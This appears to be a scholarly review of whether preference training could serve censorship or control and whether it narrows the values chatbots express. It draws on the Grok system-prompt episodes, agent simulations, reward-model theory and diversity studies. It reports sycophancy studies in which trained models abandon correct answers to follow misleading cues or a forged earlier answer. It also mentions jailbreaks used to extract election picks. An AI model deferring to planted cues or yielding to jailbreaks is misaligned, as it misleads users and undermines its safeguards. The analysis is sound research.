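Ball and Hackemann (2026) make the fullest case that preference training could serve control. In *Position*, they argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. The paper won the award for outstanding position paper at ICML, a large machine learning conference, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026). It covers data filtering and system prompts as well as preference training, and its argument has four premises.

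1. Alignment methods work for any target, so a developer can use them to withhold historical facts in the same way as bomb-making instructions.
2. A few companies, and the governments with power over them, choose the target.
3. Users can neither see the choice nor contest it.
4. Large and growing numbers of people get information from these models.

Ball and Hackemann conclude that every improvement in alignment methods also improves a tool for controlling what people know. Only their premise about the method is specific to AI training. A critic could make the rest of the argument about a search engine or a newspaper chain, so the argument needs that premise to count against preference training in particular.

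The premise is older than RLHF chatbots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a programme for training AI agents with a reward model learned from a user's feedback. It claimed that the approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", to the user's preferences and to the legal or social framework, provided there was enough feedback, though some preferences might require more than others.

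They made this claim about a design and offered no experiment to support it. They also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, because they were considering a single agent and a single user. Neutrality is a virtue in that setting, since the person who gives the feedback also lives with the result. With a chatbot, the developer collects the feedback and millions of other people get the answers, so a neutral method does nothing to protect them. Lambert and colleagues, who quote the claim, hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for specifying its ethics and for whose preferences it counted.

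The mathematics of RLHF supports the claim, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns choices into scores without any reference to what the answers are about. It applies equally whether annotators reward accurate history or a government's version of it. But some targets are still easier to reach than others. Because training mostly reweights answers the model can already give, a developer whose aims conflict with most of the training text will probably need more feedback and get less reliable results. Training can also produce habits nobody intended, like the sycophancy in OLMo 3. Ball and Hackemann need only the narrower premise that the method does not favour good targets over bad ones, and that still holds.

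They also describe how a developer could choose comparisons that favour its ideology, then hire and brief sympathetic annotators. Written principles make this easier, since the developer can edit a document instead of collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model. The result might be censorship, where the model withholds information, or manipulation, where it gives a distorted answer. Manipulation is harder to detect, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that the model is withholding something.

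Ball and Hackemann point out that a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, dominate the market, and that high costs keep others out. Governments can work through these companies by law or by controlling their access to customers. A developer that wants Chinese users has to follow Chinese content rules, and Ball and Hackemann suggest that it might apply those rules to all users to avoid the expense of regional versions. They don't name a developer that has done this.

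A survey of six countries found that the share of people using generative AI each week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, mainly to look for information. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes chatbots as an increasingly important source of public information. But Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports a Pew survey in which only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for information about elections. A developer that wanted to influence opinion would probably find more opportunities in ordinary questions about history, health or the news than in questions about how to vote.

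### Which layer a controller would choose

A developer can shape a model's answers at several layers, so it matters whether someone seeking control would choose preference training over the others. Ball and Hackemann compare three of these layers.

| | Filtering the training text | Post-training, including preference training | System prompts and output filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training pipeline | The model's weights | The running system |
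| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

A controller who objects to a recent answer would change the system prompt, which takes effect immediately and costs almost nothing. One who wanted to keep a model from learning about a massacre would filter the training text. That requires training a new model, and users could still paste an account of the massacre into the conversation.

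Preference training suits a more patient controller because it changes the model's weights. The change can persist when a business replaces the system prompt or somebody downloads an open model. Nobody can read the change from the weights as they could read a leaked prompt. But according to Ball and Hackemann, preference training affects the model less deeply than filtering does. Further training can remove its effects, and users can get around them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

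A controller would probably use several layers of control at once. Ball and Hackemann report that Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. An output filter probably made the switch, and the company would hardly have needed one if training had reliably prevented such answers.

The layers also depend on one another. An owner who steers a model's politics through its system prompt still relies on preference training to make the model follow the prompt.

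### Grok and its owner

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case of an owner reshaping a model. In 2025 a user of X, Musk's social network, asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to "low fertility rates", one of Musk's own concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

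The changes that outsiders have traced were apparently to the system prompt. Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) noted that the claims still had to be substantiated, and that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the change. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, issued different ones on 11 July, and on 15 July brought back a version that allowed politically incorrect answers. It could hardly have retrained the model that quickly.

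The New York Times measured the effect by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its developer interface and repeating them with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025), mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. xAI could therefore change Grok's political answers, but not precisely.

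xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. On the same questions, that version gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports. This comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as outsiders can get, and it suggests that the slant came from the system prompt. If training had given the model a strong conservative slant, the version without the prompt should have shown it.

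xAI had nonetheless given its annotators instructions that could have produced one. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, published in February 2025, draws on internal documents and on conversations with seven current and former employees. The company told its annotators, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" when they rated Grok's answers. Asked whether racism can affect white people, Grok was supposed to give "a hard yes", and the training document marked an answer about the impact of racism on marginalised groups as a violation. Four workers said that the methods seemed heavily to favour right-wing beliefs, and one of them thought that the training of tutors was designed to filter out people with left-leaning views.

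In Coyne's terms, xAI was hiring annotators to extend its own judgement, which was partly political. Some of the guidance would appeal to people of any politics, such as the rule against claiming that both sides have merit when they do not. The documents show what xAI asked its tutors to reward, but not how much of it the model learned. The neutral answers of the unprompted version suggest that it had not learned a strong slant by July 2025. Grok is therefore good evidence that owners already reshape chatbots to suit themselves, but weaker evidence that they do it through preference training.

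Some of the changes may not have been the owner's doing. In February 2025, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said Musk was not involved. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. If those explanations are true, a single employee could alter what Grok told everyone without asking permission, which is frightening but is a failure of institutional control over the model.

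A later test found a much larger slant, but again it was not clear that training caused it. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models through their developer interfaces to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Grok's web searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

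Grok's choice of candidate seems to depend heavily on what it finds online, although training may affect what it searches for and which results it uses. The figure for GPT suggests that a slant is not reliable evidence of an owner's intentions. OpenAI replied that it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default and that the developer interface does not reflect what ChatGPT's users see. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused to pick a candidate, but Сизов reports that Parikh got largely similar recommendations from them with simple jailbreaks.

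Grok's slant, whatever its source, can reach people who never use the chatbot. xAI also uses its language model to write Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. According to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia begins its sentence on the signing by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". One sentence is weak evidence, but another chatbot could repeat this kind of framing without its developer having chosen it.

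### Whether all such training is control

A more radical criticism is that preference training is dangerous no matter who controls it. This criticism draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used the term "pastoral power" for government through care. Those who exercise it take responsibility for each person's welfare, get to know that person and offer guidance instead of commanding and forbidding. The people they govern experience this as care, so they do not recognise it as power.

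Fukui's *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), whose title refers to harm caused by medical treatment, applies the idea to language models. Foucault found two practices at the centre of pastoral power: full confession of one's inner states, and obedience so complete that it becomes part of one's character. Fukui, a psychiatrist, sees confession in the way Constitutional AI has a model criticise its own answers, and obedience in its aim of a model that would not want to produce a harmful answer, rather than one that is only prohibited from doing so.

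According to this argument, preference training is control by nature because it changes which answers the model is inclined to give, leaving no external rule for the model to recognise and resent. The model cannot object to the training either, since the training also discourages objections. The argument applies whatever the principles contain, so on this view a kind constitution instils obedience in the same way as a cruel one.

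This argument is about models, and it needs a further step to show control over users, because a company that controls its own product does not yet control the people who use it. People who see a notice that a page is blocked know that someone blocked it, but those who get a fluent and considerate answer see only help, even if training has determined which considerations the answer leaves out. On this view, preference training would give a developer the most power over users when the model never refuses them anything.

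That last step is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it applies too broadly. A teacher, an encyclopedia and a doctor's leaflet also offer help that reflects somebody's choice of what to include. If they all exercise control, the word no longer distinguishes a model that conceals a massacre from one that declines to insult its user, and critics would need another word for what they object to. Ball and Hackemann accept that every form of alignment suppresses or alters some answers, so they propose a separate test for misuse. Researchers also dispute whether training forms character at all. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that a model trained this way learns a rule only as a penalty it incurs when someone notices a violation.

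Fukui offers experimental support for the theory from 262 simulations. In each, four AI agents spent seven simulated days in a closed research facility. Their discussions moved from introductions to politics, sex and punishment, and ended with a vote on whether to expel a member. On every turn, an agent could speak to the group, whisper to another agent, or write a private monologue.

The first series, of 141 runs in English or Japanese, compared open with hidden censorship. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In some runs a filter blocked one agent's remarks about sex, either silently or with a marker that everyone could see. In other runs an agent had private instructions to stay quiet about sex, or there was no restriction. Fukui scored the agents on a "Collective Pathology Index", which rises with the share of monologues and the number of sexual words and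 falls with the number of protective words.

In seven of the eight combinations of model and language, the index was higher under hidden censorship than under open censorship. Fukui calculates a 3.5% probability that chance alone would produce a result this lopsided. That calculation treats the eight combinations as independent, but the four models in each language took part in the same conversations and influenced one another, so the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests.

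In the comparison between hidden censorship and no censorship, only one of eight results survived correction for multiple tests, a large effect for Claude in Japanese. The censored groups contained a mixture of models, whereas the uncensored group contained four copies of Claude, so the effect could come from the mix of models rather than the censorship. Fukui acknowledges this confound and plans a further condition to remove it. For GPT-4o and Grok-2 in Japanese, the index was higher without censorship, although those differences did not survive correction.

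The second series, of 121 runs, used only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and varied its instructions. The agents had either no system prompt, Meta's standard safety prompt, or that prompt plus six principles and an order to check every output against them. The original index did not change consistently with the instructions. Fukui then built a "Dissociation Index", which also rises with monologues but adds protective words and subtracts sexual ones. The heaviest instructions raised this index by 1.2 to 4.2 standard deviations compared with no prompt, a very large effect. Fukui interprets this as outward compliance combined with inner conflict. In an early sample of runs with the heaviest instructions and hidden censorship, 67% of monologues expressed conflict directly after a compliant public statement. In the English runs with hidden censorship but no system prompt, none did.

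The size of the effect is less impressive than it looks, because Fukui designed the index to fit a pattern already visible in the data, and says that it needs a preregistered replication. The effect could also arise without any inner conflict. A model instructed to check everything it says against ethical principles will probably reflect more, use more protective language and talk less about sex, and each of these raises the index.

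A larger problem is that neither series varied preference training. The Llama model had already been through post-training in every condition, including the one with no system prompt, and Fukui changed only the instructions. Testing the theory would require comparing models that developers trained differently. The experiments may be informative about prompts and filters in groups of agents, but they do not show that training is inherently a form of control.

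If the result on hidden censorship holds up, it is evidence against that claim. Fukui writes that the relevant distinction is "between visible and invisible constraint", and a developer can change how visible a constraint is.

### What could hold a developer in check

Publishing the rules makes a constraint more visible, as Grok shows. After the "white genocide" episode, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub. When it changed the prompt in July 2025, reporters could quote the new lines almost immediately, and the New York Times used the earlier prompts in its test. Publication let people connect a strange answer with the decision behind it, though it did not prevent the change.

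The instructions to xAI's tutors, by contrast, became public only because someone showed them to a journalist. According to Begeek, the Convovo researchers found additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests in 2026. Published principles, like OpenAI's Model Spec, leave the training itself just as hidden. Lambert and colleagues observed in 2023 that finished models often face heavy scrutiny, but developers had seldom released or rigorously evaluated the reward models used to train values into them. Ball and Hackemann want developers to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They note that the European Union's AI Act already requires some disclosure to the authorities, and suggest extending it.

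Disclosure of this kind happens only if the developer cooperates or a government requires it. Where the government is itself the censor, outsiders can judge the model only by its answers. Ball and Hackemann therefore call for standard tests of political bias and suppressed information that anyone can run. They find existing tests too narrow, since most cover one country, the left–right divide, or a few topics.

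*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes an early method for detecting ideological steering through system prompts. Its main experiments used short artificial prompts, but it also compared Grok 4's real prompt with a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and the method appeared to work there too. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single altered prompt and doesn't show how often the method would succeed.

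Auditors have more trouble establishing why a model changed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same conversations about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question. Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users, and it adapted its stance to conservative users but no longer to liberal ones. The data show that Grok's behaviour changed, but not whether xAI intended the change. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so nobody can test it further. A modest remedy would be to require developers to keep old versions available to auditors.

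Users who learn of a slant they dislike can still switch to another model if there is one. Ball and Hackemann regard this as essential because they doubt that any single model can be neutral, and they compare a variety of models to a variety of newspapers. Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10% of races in the Convovo results, which suggests that some variety exists. But each model favored one party even in districts that heavily favor the other, so someone who consults only one of them gets one side. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

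Competition can also reward a slant. Otto Kässi, a former Oxford researcher who has studied data annotation, told Business Insider that xAI's approach set Grok apart from other chatbots, and that there seemed to be an audience for it. Users in such a market are freer than they would be under a monopoly, since they can switch to another chatbot. But competition doesn't make the answers more accurate, and it offers little protection where a government imposes the same rules on every developer.

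Competition helps only if people also suspect that something is wrong. Ball and Hackemann hope education can make them more alert, and cite evidence that short courses make people better at spotting misinformation. A false headline is probably easier to notice than an omission in a chatbot's answer, so the same courses may help less with chatbots. Ball and Hackemann also want researchers to do more. ICML requires authors to discuss the social impact of their work but lets many of them use a stock sentence, which Ball and Hackemann think discourages real reflection.

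The law gives users some power to contest what a developer does, but how much depends on where they live. In the European Union, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act forbid certain kinds of manipulation and discrimination and require companies to report on risks. In the United States, the constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, though officials could still apply informal pressure. The same free-speech protection may cover a company that chooses to slant its model, so American law may protect users better from the state than from an owner like Musk. Even the European rules work only where courts are independent and regulators can examine the models, including foreign ones. Experiments with public input have not given users enough power either, because the companies kept the final say.

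Alignment methods let a government censor AI less obviously than a ban would, and without depriving the country of a useful product. A model trained to avoid certain subjects still writes code and plans holidays, and its users may never ask the question that would reveal the gap. Ball and Hackemann report, without answering at length, the objection that governments do not need alignment methods to censor AI because they can ban a model outright, and that Western chatbots are already unavailable in China. A government without alignment methods would indeed still have plenty of ways to censor.

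Ball and Hackemann still think alignment research should continue. They cite reports that poorly aligned chatbots drove people to suicide, and warn that an unguarded model could help criminals and terrorists and that a misaligned system could do even more damage if it acted without supervision. Abandoning preference training also would not remove the threat of control, because institutions could still use system prompts and output filters, which are cheaper and, judging by the evidence from Grok, work quickly.

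They also set out the case against their own position. A libertarian might say that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect what people type in Word. On this view, jailbreaks are a safeguard, like the private networks that people in repressive countries use to get round internet censorship. The comparison with Word works better for opinions than for dangerous instructions, because Word does not supply the missing steps in a plan to poison someone. The argument about jailbreaks is harder to dismiss, because much alignment research aims to make refusals impossible to circumvent, and a technique that succeeds will block both a terrorist asking about explosives and a student asking about a censored massacre.

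## Whether preference training narrows the values a model expresses

Preference training can favour one set of values even when no developer or government is trying to promote it. If most annotators share a view, training may make the model express that view almost every time. The result is normative conformity, where the model's expressed values and viewpoints narrow towards those its training rewards.

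Suppose people ask a base model 100 times whether a woman should turn down a job abroad to stay near her ageing parents, and half the answers put her family first while half put her career first. If 97 answers in 100 put family first after training, the model has become more conformist. A change in the average view alone would not show this. A model that went from 30 answers favouring family to 70 would have moved towards family, but it would voice the less common view 30 times in 100 both before and after training.

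A model's style can become uniform without its values narrowing. Asked whether to take a job far from family, a trained model might open every answer with sympathy and close it with a list of things to consider, yet still recommend each option half the time. A model that defers to its users might recommend staying near family to those who hint that they want to stay, and taking the job to those who hint that they want to go. Its answers across all users would be as varied as before, though each user would hear only their own opinion. A researcher who counts distinct phrases, or who pools answers from many users, can therefore miss a change in values or report one that did not happen.

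### The charge that training imposes dominant values

In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue in four steps that preference training can impose values and make cultures more alike.

1. Preference training makes a model more predictable by holding its answers to certain norms.
2. These norms belong to a particular time and to the places where companies build the models, chiefly the United States.
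3. The model's answers therefore favour the values and language of the dominant groups there, and imply that others deserve less attention.
4. People outside those groups lose some of their freedom to shape their own values and ways of speaking, without anyone coercing them.

Hiring annotators around the world may not stop preference training from narrowing the values a model expresses. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that such annotators have an incentive to give the ratings they think their mostly Western employers want. OpenAI's early practice is consistent with this concern, since it screened its international annotators for agreement with its researchers.

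Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also dispute the idea that one set of values could suit everyone. They treat whether all people share a sizeable set of values as an empirical question, but argue that the claim that people should share one can be used to justify a kind of neo-colonialism. They concede that the motive for using a single set may be mostly commercial, since adapting training to each culture is difficult and expensive.

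This argument is philosophical, and its conclusion is only that training can contribute to homogenisation. Its weakest step is from a model that expresses a narrow range of values to a public that holds a narrower range, because people may ignore a chatbot's values or argue with them. The critique also includes the claim that preference training makes models sycophantic. The two claims are in some tension, because a model that echoes its user's opinions is not imposing anybody else's, at least on that question.

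### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

RLHF could narrow the views a model expresses even if no one intends it to. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer an answer expressing view A to an otherwise identical answer expressing view B. The odds of an annotator choosing A are then four to one, so an accurate reward model scores A higher by ln 4, or about 1.39 points. Ideal training multiplies the starting model's odds of expressing A rather than B by $4^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model expresses both views equally often, the split after training depends only on $\beta$.

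| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds of A to B after training | Share of answers voicing A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

The model reproduces the division among the annotators when $\beta$ is 1, but when $\beta$ is 0.25 it expresses the minority's view only about once in every 250 responses.

Even a $\beta$ of 1 preserves the annotators' division only if the starting model is evenly balanced. If the model already expresses A 80% of the time, training raises that to 94%. Small majorities can also grow, as when 55% among annotators becomes 88% in the model at a $\beta$ of 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". It traces this kind of bias to the drift penalty and proposes a different penalty, meant to make the model's answers match the annotators'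 preferences.

The calculation assumes an ideally trained model and annotators who chose between answers that differed only in their values. In practice, one answer is often clearer or better informed, and annotators may choose it regardless of its politics. The reward gap between the views would then be much smaller.

### What the reward model learns when people disagree

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, which a reward model has to do when annotators disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained in the usual way, on comparisons that cover all pairs equally, ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, so the annotators' comparisons act as votes. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another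 answer.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Perhaps 80% of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose the information benefits each student who needs it by ten points and annoys everyone else by one point. Including it would be better by 1.2 points per student on average, but the comparisons record only that 80% preferred the answer without it.

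Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited comparisons, any method of learning from such comparisons will sometimes rank answers differently from their average benefit. They also proved that the ranking normally follows average benefit if disagreement affects every answer in the same way, like ordinary random noise. They point out that giving strong preferences more weight could be dangerous, since it might favour the people with the most extreme views.

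In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average benefit that any permitted model could provide and the average benefit that the trained model provides. With a distortion of 2, users might get only half the benefit that was possible. Their bounds on distortion depend on how sharply people's choices reflect what benefits them, written here as $\kappa$. People choose almost at random when $\kappa$ is near zero, and nearly always choose the answer that is clearly better for them when it is large.

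If each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below $\kappa/2$ for large $\kappa$. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves that bound. It looks for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival that stays equally close to the starting model. By contrast, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ when the model has to stay close to the starting model.

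The bad case can arise with only three possible answers, X, Y and Z. Suppose $\kappa$ is 10 and one user in 2,000 gets a benefit of 1 from Y and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 1 from Z, 0.1 from X and nothing from Y. Nearly all the comparisons include Z, so the reward model scores X and Y mainly by how often they beat Z. Both almost always lose, but Y wins slightly more often because the few users who benefit from it almost always choose it over Z. If the starting model hardly ever produces Z, the drift penalty keeps training from making Z common. Training then pushes the model towards Y instead of X, even though X would give the average user about 200 times as much benefit.

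In this example, a tiny minority prevails over almost everyone else, so it does not support the charge that RLHF imposes the majority's values. The example is also unusual. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. When the two match and developers cap extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $\kappa$, the best possible apart from a constant factor.

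Some mismatch is common in practice. For example, many of OLMo 3's preference pairs came from other models. But the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

A high average benefit to users does not show whether a model's values have become narrower. If the model knows nothing about who is asking, it maximizes average benefit by always giving the answer that is best on average. It could therefore score almost perfectly on this measure without ever expressing a minority's view.

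*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that values such as liberty and equality have no common unit, so no way of weighting them in one score could be correct. Spizzirri accepts that a system still has to act, and that acting means settling conflicts between these values. Developers can therefore accept the argument and still choose a weighting, but it gives them a good reason not to present that choice as a measurement.

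### What experiments have measured

Early experiments mostly examined wording and content. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made a model's answers less varied, both when it answered one prompt repeatedly and across different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models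 wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

These comparisons between models cannot isolate the effect of preference training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different models may resemble one another because of shared data or synthetic text. Their human ratings are more relevant to disagreement. Twenty-five people judged each answer or pair of answers, and reward models matched their ratings less well where people's preferences diverged, even though the answers were of similar overall quality.

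Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the standard of comparison. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point. Those answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, though Jiang and colleagues caution that this is not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request will share a topic and usually a format, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those also had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. The obvious comparison would be with human answers to the same requests, but nobody collected them.

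Neither study provides much evidence about values. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% used a river. That is a striking lack of variety, but a preference for river metaphors isn't a moral or political view.

Karouzos and colleagues come closer to answering the question by comparing versions of OLMo 3 from each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

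| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came from imitating example answers. The largest drop was in the Think version, whose examples came from only two other models. DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left by then. Reinforcement learning by itself, with rewards for things such as correct mathematics, removed little. Preference training therefore caused some of the narrowing in these models, but less than half.

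The measures also gave conflicting results. On creative writing, the Think version's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Anyone who looked only at the wording would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

The Think version lost 78% of its diversity of meaning on PRISM, a task that tests whether models offer more than one perspective on contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether answers to the same prompt contradicted each other. On balance, the Think version's answers still contradicted each other while the Instruct version's did not, which they interpret as a narrowing of stance in Instruct. They couldn't tell whether the contradictions in Think reflected a range of views or mere incoherence. Another weakness of the measure is that a model would look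 completely uniform if it fairly set out both sides of a dispute in all 16 answers.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) measured values more directly. It used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural spectrum. One spectrum runs from collectivism to individualism, and another from preferring flexibility to preferring structure, for example when deciding whether to plan a trip in detail. For each of six spectrums, the researchers trained copies of a model towards one end or the other, using imitation, RLHF or DPO. They then tested the copies on held-out questions, including all those about work and family.

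After training, the models' ordinary answers mostly favored the side they had been trained on. Models trained by imitation chose that side on nearly all the questions held back from training after seeing only a small fraction of the training data. This happened for both sides of all six spectrums, even when the base model had leaned the other way, and also when the models answered in their own words.

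The models also became worse at taking the opposite view when Dierking and colleagues told them to. In the multiple-choice tests, a model that failed to follow the instruction gave the trained side's answer whichever view the prompt requested. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker drift penalty made this decline worse. In most failures, the model could not identify which of the two answers fitted the requested view, so refusal explains only a small share of them.

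These experiments are the best available evidence that preference training can cause normative conformity, because they varied the direction and strength of training and kept everything else fixed. This kind of loss is also more serious than a narrow default, since a user who notices the default can no longer correct it by asking. But Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained each model on one-sided examples, whereas commercial training mixes many aims. They do not claim to describe deployed models, and it is still unclear how far those models have narrowed.

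### To whom the model conforms

A model trained on people's approval may learn to please whoever is asking instead of adopting its annotators' values. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to the base and trained versions of five models. They then repeated the questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested.

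The base version of Llama 3.1 8B abandoned a correct answer 11 times, and the trained version about 5,950 times. In four of the five families, the base model did this between 0.2% and 3.9% as often as its trained counterpart. A base model may have fewer correct answers to abandon, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. Qwen 2.5 was the exception, with 5,580 cases for the base model and about 3,680 for the trained one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the base model's high count may be partly due to its pretraining text, some of which the developer had filtered and written using earlier trained models.

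The result covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference pairs. The questions were also about facts and reasoning, not contested values. Only one of the seven kinds of cue was a user's opinion. Others included distracting facts, misleading worked examples and a forged earlier answer attributed to the model. OLMo 2 deferred to the forged answer about 99% of the time. The trained models were therefore deferring to material in the prompt, whoever had put it there. In principle, a business could exploit this weakness through its system prompt.

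This seems to conflict with the results of Dierking and colleagues, whose trained models ignored explicit instructions to take the other side. The difference is probably that Dierking and colleagues always rewarded the same side, while ordinary feedback often rewards agreement. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which both people and reward models preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones. A chatbot may well defer to its users where annotators liked agreement and resist them where training consistently rewarded one answer. Grok 4.3's uneven treatment of conservative and liberal users on abortion fits this pattern.

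Deference to users weakens the charge that developers impose their values, but people who get their own opinions back encounter fewer others. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that agreement from something that sounds knowledgeable may lead people to overestimate how much support their views have. To distinguish deference from conformity, a researcher can ask a model the same question without any hint of the user's opinion, then with a hint in each direction. A conformist model gives much the same answer each time, while a deferential one follows the hint.

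### Which range is worth restoring

Training is meant to cause some narrowing. If a base model gives 16 different answers to a sum, at least 15 of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost diversity was among correct answers. The share was 38% on a programming test and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. They also cite work by Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-trained models keep more diversity than other models when low-quality answers are excluded.

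The same defence applies to some values. Recommending beating a child in one answer out of 50 does not give a model a richer range of views. But moral questions have no agreed test of correctness, so nobody can divide the loss into errors and legitimate opinions as Karouzos and colleagues did for programming. Somebody has to decide which views a reasonable person could hold. Critics therefore need to show that narrowing removed views worth keeping, and defenders need a reason for removing them beyond most annotators' dislike of them.

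A model could express a wider range of values by setting out the main views in every answer, adopting whichever view the user requests, or varying its own view from one answer to the next. Varying its view would keep minority opinions in circulation across millions of conversations, but it would be strange for an individual user, who could ask for advice twice and get opposite answers.

Dierking and colleagues tested a simple remedy for models that can no longer adopt the view a user requests. They took copies of Llama 3.1 that had almost entirely lost this ability and trained them to match answers to views. After a few updates, the models could again take either side when instructed on more than 90% of the questions held back from training, and their default views stayed largely the same. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the training questions were worded similarly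 to the test questions.

They also propose letting the developer set a target for how often each view should appear. In the ideal case, the share of answers expressing view $s$ becomes

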